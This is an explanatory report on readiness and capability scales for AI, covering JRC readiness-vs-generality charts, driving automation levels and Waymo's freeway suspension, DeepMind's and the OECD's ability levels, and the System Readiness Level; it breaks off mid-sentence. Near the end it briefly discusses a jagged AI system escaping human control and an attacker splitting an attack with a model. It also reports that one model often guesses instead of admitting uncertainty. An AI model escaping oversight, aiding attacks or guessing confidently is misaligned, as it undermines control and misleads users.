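Martell put all of generative AI at one level. Researchers working with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) would instead rate a technology separately for each breadth of use. Their 2022 ratings of home cleaning robots show why a single TRL would be right for at most one kind of robot. Robots that only vacuumed floors were at TRL 9, since many homes already had one. Robots that handled household objects, for example to fold laundry, were at TRL 3, and a robot that could do most chores was at TRL 1.

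*Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) introduced the method, called readiness-vs-generality charts. A larger team revised the ratings in 2022 and added technologies such as large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

### How the charts work

A chart plots TRL on the vertical axis and generality on the horizontal axis. Generality is the range of tasks and conditions in which people expect the technology to work.

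Assessors first divide the technology's possible uses into layers, each containing the one before it. No standard scale of generality exists, so they usually base the layers on the field's history. Each layer is defined by the range of situations the technology covers and the difficulty of the conditions. For speech recognition, a larger vocabulary widens the range, and background noise makes the conditions harder.

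For each layer, the assessors look for documented examples in research papers and products. They assign the TRL of the most advanced team or company rather than an average, because competitors quickly copy digital technology. If the evidence is limited or experts disagree, they give a range.

A panel of specialists then checks the ratings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the panel independent, but 14 of the 16 people on the 2020 panel worked for the European Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, which also employed the three authors. GAO wants assessors from outside the programme, so it would probably expect a more independent panel. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also recommend consulting more outside experts.

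Both axes are ordinal, so the exact slope between two points means nothing, but the curve's general shape can be informative. A steep drop from one layer to the next suggests that the broader use needs fundamental research. If the curve stays flat at a middling TRL, the basic ideas probably work and the remaining obstacles are more likely to be safety, ease of use or public expectations. The team considers flat curves more promising. But a flat curve that never reaches 9 may also mean that no industry has developed around the technology to pay for improvements.

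The curve's shape also depends on where the assessors draw the layers. Splitting one broad layer into three can turn a single steep drop into several smaller ones, so it is risky to compare the curves of two technologies whose layers came from different sources.

Funding bodies have a particular reason to ask about generality. Many European calls for research proposals require a certain TRL, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that researchers may reach it by solving a simplified problem in one carefully chosen domain. On a chart of readiness against generality, such a project would gain readiness but not generality.

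### Speech recognition in four layers

The 2022 ratings for speech recognition show how much the breadth of use can matter.

| Layer | What the system handles | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited voice commands | Fixed instructions from a small vocabulary | 9 |
| 2. Continuous speech, large vocabulary | Dictation and voice assistants in restricted domains | 9 |
| 3. Free speech in restricted contexts | Any vocabulary, distant speakers, noise, accents | 3 to 7 |
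| 4. Native-level speech in any context | Several languages and spontaneous speech, even in adverse conditions | 1 to 3 |

The evidence for the first layer includes a talking doll from the 1980s. The evidence for the second includes dictation software and call routing, which worked well but had trouble with noise, accents and people far from the microphone.

A hospital that wanted its doctors to dictate their notes in 2022 could have used this table. Dictation by a doctor alone in a quiet office was in the second layer, but dictation on a busy ward, with a patient talking in the next bed, was in the third, where the best systems were still prototypes at most. A single rating of 9 for "speech recognition" would not have shown this difference.

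These ratings are out of date because they cover the best systems as of 2020. Automatic transcripts of meetings with several speakers have since become routine, so the third layer would rate much higher today. The layers remain useful, because a buyer in 2026 still needs to know whether a supplier tested its product in a quiet office or on a hospital ward.

Machine translation is a less successful example. The team adapted an older five-step scale. The first three steps, all at TRL 9, run from a human translator who uses software to a program that produces rough translations alone. The last two require high quality, first in restricted domains (TRL 1 to 3) and then in unrestricted ones (TRL 1). The steep drop in readiness after the third step therefore comes from a higher standard of quality and has little to do with the range of texts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede that autonomy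 and quality don't necessarily match generality, but they kept the scale because they found its last two steps the most interesting.

### Language models and assistants in 2022

Large multimodal models and virtual assistants each got three layers.

| Layer | Multimodal models | TRL in 2022 | Virtual assistants | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language tasks | High | Fixed written queries in one domain | 9 |
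| 2 | Images, sound and other non-linguistic tasks | 3 to 5 | Spoken queries in many domains | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | Reasoning and common sense | 1 to 3 | Open-ended conversation; anticipating what the user needs | 1 to 3 |

The best language model in the assessment was GPT-3, which could already write essays and summarise long texts. The evidence for images came mainly from early systems such as DALL-E, which generated pictures from written descriptions.

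Both third layers have since changed a great deal. People now routinely ask assistants such as ChatGPT about any subject, and a model that can solve research-level mathematics problems is past early research into reasoning.

The curves had mixed success as forecasts. The team counted the curve for multimodal models among the flat, promising ones, and progress was fast. Open-ended conversation also arrived soon, although by the same rule the steep drop at the end of the assistants' curve implied a long wait. The team had half expected it to come quickly because companies were investing so heavily.

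The order in which abilities arrived is harder to fit into the charts. In 2022 the team expected the broadest assistants to understand irony, meaningful pauses and context, but not to do complex reasoning, which it left to other technologies such as expert systems. Mowshowitz describes nearly the reverse when he complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hard problems than at working out what users want.

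### When a broad layer fails to contain a narrow task

Nested layers should ensure that "no smaller task or situation is left out", as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put it. If a system has to handle everything in a layer to earn that layer's rating, the curve can never rise as the layers get broader, because any system that is ready for a broader layer is also ready for the narrower ones inside it.

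This is true by definition, even for a model with uneven abilities. But in practice nobody can test everything in a broad layer, so assessors look at examples and infer the rest. An uneven model can pass the examples and still fail on something much narrower.

GPT-6 Astra would be very hard to place on the 2022 chart. Its mathematics would put it near the top of the third layer, but that layer also includes common sense about physical objects and other people's minds, and the model does poorly on everyday scenes. It is also weak at counting objects in a picture, which belongs to the second layer. The chart would hide the counting errors if the assessor gave the third layer a 9 for the mathematics, and it would hide the mathematics if the assessor rated both layers low because of the counting. Redrawing the layers wouldn't solve this, because neither skill contains the other.

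The facial recognition chart has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The fourth of its five layers requires high accuracy for people of any age, sex or ethnicity, and the fifth adds people wearing medical masks. A system that recognised masked faces well but was less accurate for women than for men would have no proper place on the chart. The two requirements are independent, and masks come last only because the need arose with the pandemic.

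A single axis can show few combinations of independent requirements. If a technology either meets or fails each of *n* requirements, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. A series of nested layers can include at most *n* + 1 of them, because each new layer must add at least one requirement. The chart can show three of the four combinations of fairness and masks, but only 11 of the 1,024 combinations of ten requirements.

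Many of those combinations may never occur, since abilities tend to improve together. A chart loses no information if a technology's abilities always develop in the same order. It loses the most when they develop in an order people wouldn't expect, as they do in foundation models.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered rating independent niches instead of nested layers. They preferred nesting partly because developers could otherwise fill a chart with high ratings by building many very specific solutions. They also noticed that errors can cluster in one niche. For example, a face recognition system that scores 70% on a benchmark may make most of its mistakes on noisy pictures. They suggest a much higher pass mark, such as 99%. But a system could still reach 99% while failing every picture in a niche that makes up less than 1% of the test.

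### Driving levels and operational design domains

Engineers of automated cars have the most developed way of tying a rating to conditions. They give each system both a level of automation and an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include road type, speed, traffic, light, weather and mapped area.

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, first published the levels in 2014. The JRC team used them as the layers of its chart for self-driving cars.

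| SAE level | Who drives | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | 9 |
| 1 | The system steers or controls the speed | 9 |
| 2 | The system does both, and the driver supervises | 9 |
| 3 | The system drives, but a person must take over if asked | 5 to 9 |
| 4 | The system drives within its domain and needs nobody to take over | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | The system drives anywhere a skilled driver could | Up to 4 |

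These levels mainly describe how a person and a system divide the work, and they don't measure breadth. A level 4 shuttle on one fixed route covers far fewer situations than a level 2 system that helps drivers on any motorway, so the levels aren't nested in the way the chart requires.

A driving system's level of automation depends on its domain, the conditions in which it operates. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is at level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in bad weather. Calling it "a level 4 system" without stating the conditions would be as misleading as calling a language model "TRL 9" without naming a use. The team considers level 5 somewhat ill-defined because it has no such conditions.

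The 2022 rating for level 4 shows how combining several domains can lower a score. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020. Under the team's rule of rating the most advanced company, that service arguably deserved an 8 or 9 for its small domain. But the team also considered lorries, car parks and delivery vehicles, and gave level 4 as a whole a range of 4 to 7, with 5 the most common.

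In California, a manufacturer has to identify the domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, according to the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026). The DMV approved an expanded domain for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). In August 2026, Waymo (2026) described its intended domain as all types of road, including freeways, at all speed limits and in all weather except widespread snow or ice.

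### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo's cars have an excellent safety record overall. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Yet California barred the cars from its freeways in November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, lists six occasions, starting in April, on which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

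Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 driving systems and had updated all of its driverless cars by June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down if it detected it might be in one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides, which had started in November 2025, began to return on July 29, 2026, first in Phoenix.

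In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted Waymo's freeway driving from November 11. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway routes in five of its 13 operating areas.

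The safety record and the ban are compatible. The 82% is an average over all driving, and the public had access to freeway rides for only about six months of the period it covers. A count of injury crashes also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt no one, and Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi for a trip across town should still give the 82% a lot of weight.

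The failures also show that nesting narrow uses within broad ones can mislead assessors even when the technology is much narrower than a language model. The cars handled freeways well enough to win approval for them, but they could not handle construction zones, a small part of the freeway that most drivers would recognise from the cones.

A condition in an operational design domain works only if the system or its operator can tell when the condition no longer holds. Waymo can easily keep its cars off freeways because freeways are on the map. The DMV could in principle have excluded only construction zones, but a car can't stay out of one it doesn't recognise. Waymo's remedy in June had included better ways to identify planned construction zones in advance, but these can't help with a closure that officers create on the spot.

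California's restriction applies only to freeways, so Waymo could continue to drive on city streets. A single rating for the whole service would have either overstated its readiness for freeways or understated its readiness for city streets.

### Writing a domain for free-form requests

A hospital could try to write an operational design domain for a model that drafts discharge letters. This table shows what it might contain.

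| Condition | Limit | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors on two named wards | Yes, from the login |
| Input | Typed English records of up to 20 pages | Mostly |
| Task | Draft a letter from what the record states | Only by interpreting the request |
| Abilities needed | No counting and no calculation of doses | Sometimes not until the model starts work |

The first two rows resemble the road types and speeds in a driving domain, but the last two are much harder to enforce. If a doctor asks the model to "include how many tablets she has left", this sounds like part of an ordinary letter, but the model may need to subtract several doses recorded on different pages. Another model could check the request, but it might also miss some cases.

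Existing proposals cover parts of such a domain. Streilein's lists of required capabilities would help fill in the last row, and Lavin and colleagues' TRL Card could record the model's known weaknesses. But both work best when someone has already decided what the system is for, and neither provides a way to describe every request a general assistant might receive.

Even a complete description might use the wrong categories. "Freeway" is a useful category because regulators and engineers understand it and freeways have a lot in common. But the requests that a model gets wrong may have nothing in common that a person would notice, so the model may get one request right and another wrong even though the two look identical to a doctor.

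The driving levels also require a level 4 system that is about to leave its domain to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over and stopping. A language model could do the equivalent by declining the request or passing it to a person. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to guess, so it would often answer anyway. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses at facts, so it comes much closer to meeting this requirement, although a model that says it doesn't know a date may still miscount tablets with confidence.

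A more practical option is to restrict the requests. The hospital could replace the chat window with a button that always sends the same instruction along with the patient's record. Doctors would lose the ability to make other requests, and that ability may be why the hospital wanted a general model. But assessors could test the button on a large sample of past records and give it a TRL for those two wards. The records would still contain free text, abbreviations and the occasional wrong page, and the hospital would need to check for changes in how doctors write them. Sampling records is still easier than predicting everything a doctor might type into a chat window, because the hospital already has thousands of them.

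## Levels of general AI ability and how they place uneven systems

The hospital can test a button that always sends the same instruction, because its use is narrow. Many buyers keep the chat window because they want a model that can handle whatever comes up, so they need to know how capable it is in general. Two frameworks rate AI ability in levels set by comparison with people, regardless of how far anyone has tested or deployed the system. One is from researchers at Google DeepMind, and the other is from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds.

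### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The examples in the table date from 2023.

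| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowds of people working online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None |
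| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Level 4 is now "Exceptional", the name that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses in its survey of such scales.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a model's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. This makes the general column very demanding, since hardly any individual would count as Competent at most tasks. A typical accountant, for example, is at the 50th percentile for accounting but far below the typical chemist in chemistry. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes an easier comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

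The levels describe what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a model could be Expert while its TRL was still low. Morris and colleagues leave out deployment because laws and public attitudes can delay it, but they accept that people may get less from a system than its level suggests. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can, but not as Virtuoso, because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. It might have been only Competent for most users, who found it hard to write good prompts.

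### How many tasks must meet the level

Morris and colleagues place a general system at a level if it reaches that level's performance on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the team classed them as Emerging AGI. The team also recommended that developers publish a model's full mix of performance levels in its documentation.

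The team declined to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". It expected the figure to be very high but probably not 100%, because people aren't consistent across all tasks either. The percentage matters a great deal for an uneven system. Suppose a model is Expert at 70 of 100 test tasks, Competent at 20 and Emerging at 10.

| Share of tasks that must meet the level | Model's level |
|---|---|
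| More than half | Expert |
| 90% | Competent |
| 100% | Emerging |

Nobody has agreed on the 100 tasks either. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the test and whether some should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. GPT-6 Astra therefore has no settled level. Its mathematics would probably be at Virtuoso or above, but it does much worse than most people on everyday scenes. That weakness would hardly affect its level if vision were a single entry among fifty, but could lower it by one if the test had separate entries for counting, judging sizes and reading people's intentions.

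Percentiles also exaggerate small differences on easy tasks. If nearly everyone scores between 90% and 96%, a model that scores 88% ranks near the bottom despite making few mistakes. An assessor would need the raw score to distinguish that model from one that gets half the answers wrong.

Morris and colleagues give two practical tests, which can place the same uneven model both below a level and at it. Under the first, a system is below a level if testers find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Under the second, a system has the level "for practical purposes" if it passes the majority of a good benchmark, because any failures that testers haven't found should be too unusual to matter. This is a sensible assumption about a person, but a model's undiscovered failures might include a task as ordinary as counting tablets.

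The grid also has only two columns for breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers five levels of generality instead, which *Defining AI Agents* describes as a response to the choice between narrow and general. Five levels would separate a model that has mastered a few fields from one that has mastered most of them, but a buyer still couldn't tell from the level which fields are missing.

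### From most tasks to a floor

In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues described the same levels differently. They wrote that the floor of a system's general capabilities sets its level, and that peaks rise above that floor.

If the floor means the lowest result on any ability, it is much stricter than "most tasks". GPT-6 Astra would then have no level, because even Emerging requires the performance of an unskilled person, and the model does worse than ordinary adults on everyday scenes. Morris and colleagues probably mean something looser, since they present the floor as a reading of the 2023 levels and don't announce a new rule.

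*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does propose a literal floor. It groups abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and tests each family with several batteries of tasks:

*family score = lowest score on any battery in the family*

To reach a level, a system must pass that level's threshold in every family. If vision were a family and counting one of its batteries, GPT-6 Astra's poor counting result would be its vision score, despite its much better result on fine discrimination.

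Morris and colleagues think a system with peaks in the right places could transform a sector long before its floor reached the level of AGI, so they don't use the floor to predict a system's effects. Such a system might replace workers in some jobs if its floor were perhaps Competent and its peaks matched the skills those jobs require. They expect much less from a model whose floor is still Emerging, because even a brilliant mathematician needs some memory and planning to get anything done.

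They offer these as hypotheses and have no data on them. GPT-6 Astra casts doubt on the last one if "floor" includes every ability, because a pre-release version settled two open conjectures despite having trouble counting objects in pictures. The hypothesis is more plausible if the floor covers only abilities that nearly all work depends on, such as memory and planning, but then someone has to decide which abilities those are.

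### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD rates nine abilities separately and doesn't combine the ratings. It released its AI Capability Indicators as a beta version in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark qualitative steps, such as the step from understanding problems in technical notation to understanding them in everyday language.

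A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped to build the scales, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Experts assign the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. They use benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD had a relatively large amount of evidence for vision. In a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600, about half were at level 2, only three were at level 4 and none were at level 5. No comprehensive benchmark existed for creativity, so the experts relied on examples.

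The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* cover the best systems as of November 2024. The last column gives the level for language models alone, where the OECD states one.

| Scale | Level | Systems at that level | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning software | 1 |
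| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Not stated |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Not stated |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Not stated |

No single system had all the abilities in the second column, so anyone who read the nine numbers as a profile of ChatGPT would have overrated its problem solving and creativity. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out that older symbolic software still beat language models at problem solving.

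The OECD attributes the evenness of the ratings to the way it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so every rating came out as 2 or 3. A rating of 3 for both vision and language doesn't show that AI is equally close to human ability in both. The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts.

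### Partly meeting a level

The OECD gives two versions of its rule for a system that meets only part of a level's description. In the overview, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the capability at that level. In the methods chapter, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects up to that level, though an individual system may lack some of them because the ratings describe the state of the art rather than one product.

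On the language scale, the experts applied the lenient version of the rule. They put language models at level 3 because the models had most of that level's abilities, even though they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The experts were stricter on problem solving. Language models could take problems in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but the OECD placed them nearer level 1 because of the kinds of problem they could handle. An outsider couldn't have predicted these decisions from the rule, though both may have been reasonable, since a system that understands a problem but can't solve it isn't much use.

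The experts also disagreed about how hard some weaknesses would be to fix. On the knowledge scale, systems don't overcome the problem of made-up facts until level 5, while on the metacognition scale they can evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to align the scales.

### Checking the ratings against current systems

The OECD planned the first update of its indicators for the beginning of 2026. Early that year, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described them as a beta version and named updating them as a priority. The OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications through late May 2026, and none of them includes revised ratings.

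The old ratings for language models are now too low in at least two areas. In problem solving, level 3 includes mathematics and science problems stated in everyday words, and GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics. In creativity, the OECD rated language models at level 2 because they supposedly couldn't produce anything substantially beyond existing human knowledge, but a proof of an open conjecture does go substantially beyond it.

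Robotic intelligence is harder to judge. The OECD gives high-performance driving in diverse and changing environments as one example of level 5. Waymo's cars do much of this, but the level's description calls for a robot that can do many jobs, and they do only one. They also drove into construction zones, which suggests trouble with a level 3 skill, coping with moderate changes in the surroundings.

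Metacognition shows the problem most clearly. In the example of a level 5 task, an assistant must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and e-mail it to a man called Jason. It has to work out whether the file exists and whether it can use the e-mail system. An AI agent with access to a computer can now do this. But even level 2 requires a system to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses instead.

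The knowledge scale puts household tasks at level 4 and scientific research at level 5. Language models now contribute to mathematics research but can't tidy a kitchen. The experts ordered the levels by how difficult they expected each step to be for AI, but progress hasn't followed that order.

### Failing a lower level after meeting a higher one

On the DeepMind grid, a system can't meet a higher level and fail a lower one on the same task, because anyone at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. It can only fail the lower level on a different task, which reduces the share of tasks on which it meets that level. A few such failures leave its overall level unchanged, but many lower it. Under the strict floor in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, failing one battery blocks a level.

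On an OECD scale, the conflict can occur within one ability because each level describes different things. An assessor who rated an AI agent's metacognition under the "most aspects" rule could overlook its guessing. Under the "all aspects" rule, the assessor would have to keep the agent at level 1, even if it could run Jason's errands all day.

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which would make level 5 the minimum for each scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead reports a score from 0% to 100%.

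### Whether the floor or the peaks matter more

The best argument for a floor is that a system with gaps in its abilities may not be able to replace a person. The OECD expects full automation to be possible where AI has all the capabilities a task requires, and collaboration with people where it has only some. A hospital that replaced a pharmacy assistant with a model would still need someone to count the tablets. Users may miss such a gap because, as Morris and colleagues warn, they see what a model does best and assume that its floor is high too.

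But this argument supports a floor only across the skills the job requires. A translator, for example, doesn't need to count objects in photographs. The OECD took this approach in May 2026 when it compared AI's levels with each occupation's requirements. A smaller gap means AI is closer to having the required abilities. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports gaps of 2.0 for production occupations and 5.8 for legal ones.

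The argument for tracking a system's strongest abilities is that they can make it valuable or dangerous even if its weakest ones don't improve. Morris and colleagues imagine a sudden jump in the ability to find software vulnerabilities, which could put power grids and banks at risk before their defenders were ready. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" had already warned about a model becoming strong in chemical engineering before it became strong in ethical reasoning.

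People can also make up for a jagged model's weaknesses with little effort, because the tasks it fails are often easy for them. A mathematician can count the objects in a diagram and leave the proof to the model. Morris and colleagues therefore expect very jagged systems to work alongside people more often than replace them. Smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they became cheaper than people, and then replace many workers quickly. An attacker can divide work with a jagged model in the same way, doing the easy parts of an attack and leaving the hard ones to the model.

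Morris and colleagues argue that the floor also matters for safety. A complicated attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may be an early sign of danger. A very jagged system may also depend on people to carry out a long plan, which makes it less likely to escape their control. This is much less reassuring when the system is helping a determined person than when it is acting alone. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the floor and the peaks, and their jaggedness index is one way to summarise the spread.

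According to Morris and colleagues, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already focus on specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks. Each capability has its own threshold, so a model that crosses the one for cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards even if it can't count the people in a photograph.

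## The arithmetic of combining uneven ratings

An AI company's safety team can keep a separate threshold for each dangerous capability because it makes a separate decision about each one. A manager who has to approve or reject a whole system often wants a single number to base that decision on. This requires choosing an aggregation rule, which turns several ratings into one. Averaging, the obvious choice, doesn't work for TRLs.

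### Why averaging TRLs is unsound

Suppose a hospital is comparing two dictation systems, each with two critical technologies, a microphone and a speech recogniser. System A's microphone is at TRL 9 and its recogniser is at TRL 3. System B's microphone is at TRL 6 and its recogniser is at TRL 5. The average is 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so A looks more mature.

TRLs form an ordinal scale, so their numbers give only an order. Level 6 is above level 5 and below level 9, but nobody has measured the distances between them. Any other rising series of numbers would give the same order, so a sound conclusion about the two systems shouldn't depend on which series is used. The table shows the effect of renumbering levels 3, 5, 6 and 9 as 1, 5, 7 and 9.

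| | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, usual labels | 6 | 5.5 | A |
| Average, new labels | 5 | 6 | B |
| Minimum, usual labels | 3 | 5 | B |
| Minimum, new labels | 1 | 5 | B |

The microphones and recognisers are the same as before, yet B now has the higher average. B has the higher minimum both times, because new labels in the same order can't change which rating is lowest. Comparing minimums assumes that TRL 5 for a microphone ranks equal to TRL 5 for a recogniser, which is reasonable because the same test settings define both. Relabelling also doesn't affect a count of how many ratings reach a given level, which is how the "most tasks" rule for AGI levels works.

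Averaging would make sense if the levels were evenly spaced on a relevant measure, such as the work needed to reach each one. GAO's experience suggests they aren't, since later levels tend to be harder to reach. System A might then be closer to completion than B after all, because A has only one technology left to take through the hard final levels and B has two. The minimum rating doesn't help estimate the remaining work, but it does limit what anyone can claim about the whole system today. If A's recogniser has worked only in the laboratory, nobody can have shown that A works in real use.

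### The System Readiness Level

Engineers wanted a rating for whole systems because TRLs cover technologies one at a time, and systems often fail where two parts meet. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies separately. One used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

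Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology presented the System Readiness Level (SRL) as a solution in 2006. It adds a nine-level rating, the Integration Readiness Level (IRL), for each connection between technologies. At IRL 1, designers have chosen a medium for the connection. At IRL 3, the two technologies can exchange data that both can interpret, and at IRL 9, the connection has worked on real missions.

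To calculate the SRL, an assessor first divides every TRL and IRL by 9. A missing connection counts as 0, and each technology's connection to itself counts as 1. The value for technology *i* is then:

*SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) / number of connections of i, including the one to itself*

The part in brackets is one row of a matrix multiplication. The SRL of the whole system is the plain average of these values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sauser and colleagues match SRL ranges to phases of a defence programme: 0.40 to 0.59 is technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 is system development, and 0.80 to 0.89 is production. They derived the ranges from sample systems and were still validating them.

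Sauser and colleagues' main example uses made-up ratings for 20 technologies on a family of US Navy ships. The system's SRL is 0.76, which places it in the system development phase. One technology is at TRL 9, but both its connections are only at IRL 5, so its own value is 0.58, a phase behind the system. An ordinary readiness assessment might have judged it finished. Sauser and colleagues warn against judging a system by the overall figure alone and recommend looking at the spread of values for the separate technologies.

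### What critics found wrong with it

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, objects that the SRL formula multiplies and adds ordinal ratings. Dividing TRL 6 by 9 gives 0.67, but this doesn't mean the technology is two-thirds mature. Sauser and colleagues had conceded that they treat ordinal ratings as numbers, and compared this with a student's grade point average. Kujawski replies that a grade point average lets good grades make up for bad ones, which is dangerous when the low rating belongs to a critical technology. He adds that calculating a grade point average doesn't involve multiplying grades together.

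For example, one system has three technologies, at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The connection between technologies 1 and 2 is only at IRL 1, the one between 2 and 3 is at IRL 7, and there is none between 1 and 3. The SRL is 0.52, but readers can't tell from that figure that one connection barely exists. If the engineers add a perfect connection between technologies 1 and 3, the SRL rises to 0.58. The value for technology 3 also rises, from 0.59 to 0.73, exceeding its own normalized TRL of 0.67, although nobody has improved technology 3 itself.

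If every technology and every other connection in this system were at level 9, the SRL would be 0.80 even with the weak connection still at IRL 1. By Sauser and colleagues' ranges, the programme would be ready for production, although two of its three parts could not signal to each other.

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, calls the matrix operations "meaningless" for such data. He had already suggested two replacements that need no arithmetic. One is a table of how many technologies and connections are at each level. The other is a pair of numbers, the lowest technology rating and the lowest connection rating. For the three-technology system the pair is (6, 1), and a manager can see from the 1 that the problem is in the connections. Kujawski concedes that neither replacement would predict the cost or time needed to finish the system.

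In an e-mail that Kujawski reproduces, Sauser replied that the SRL was working well for all the team's customers. GAO reports that several programmes have used a later version of the method successfully, though it has a shorter record than ordinary readiness assessments. Both sides could be right, because a team has to list and rate every connection to calculate an SRL, and that work would reveal a weak one whatever the formula. Kujawski's table requires the same list.

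Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, tried to fix the formula. He multiplies each technology's TRL by the average readiness of its connections and by a manufacturing rating, scaling the result so that it can't exceed the TRL. This prevents a technology from gaining maturity just by being connected to something. But Ross still averages the results (in one example, TRLs of 3, 2 and 4 average to 3), so relabelling the levels could still change which system scores higher. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, set out four properties that any such formula should have.

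Concerns about the mathematics have hindered acceptance of the SRL, according to the thesis *Evaluating System Readiness Level Reversal Characteristics Using Incidence Matrices*. Yet engineers haven't dropped it. A presentation published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2026) raises the question of whether it could help convey the maturity of a complex system.

Some new scales for AI also use ordinal ratings. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several domains and computes one generality score from the results. The three marks are ordinal, so a model given 0.5 in a domain isn't necessarily halfway between one given 0 and one given 1. Changing the middle mark to 0.3 would keep the marks in the same order but could change how the models rank by generality score.

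### How far a strength can offset a weakness

Many AI scores carry more information than a TRL. If a score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right, the step from 40 to 50 is as many tasks as the step from 80 to 90, and 0 means none at all. Averaging such scores is legitimate, but there is more than one kind of average. The power mean includes the common ones:

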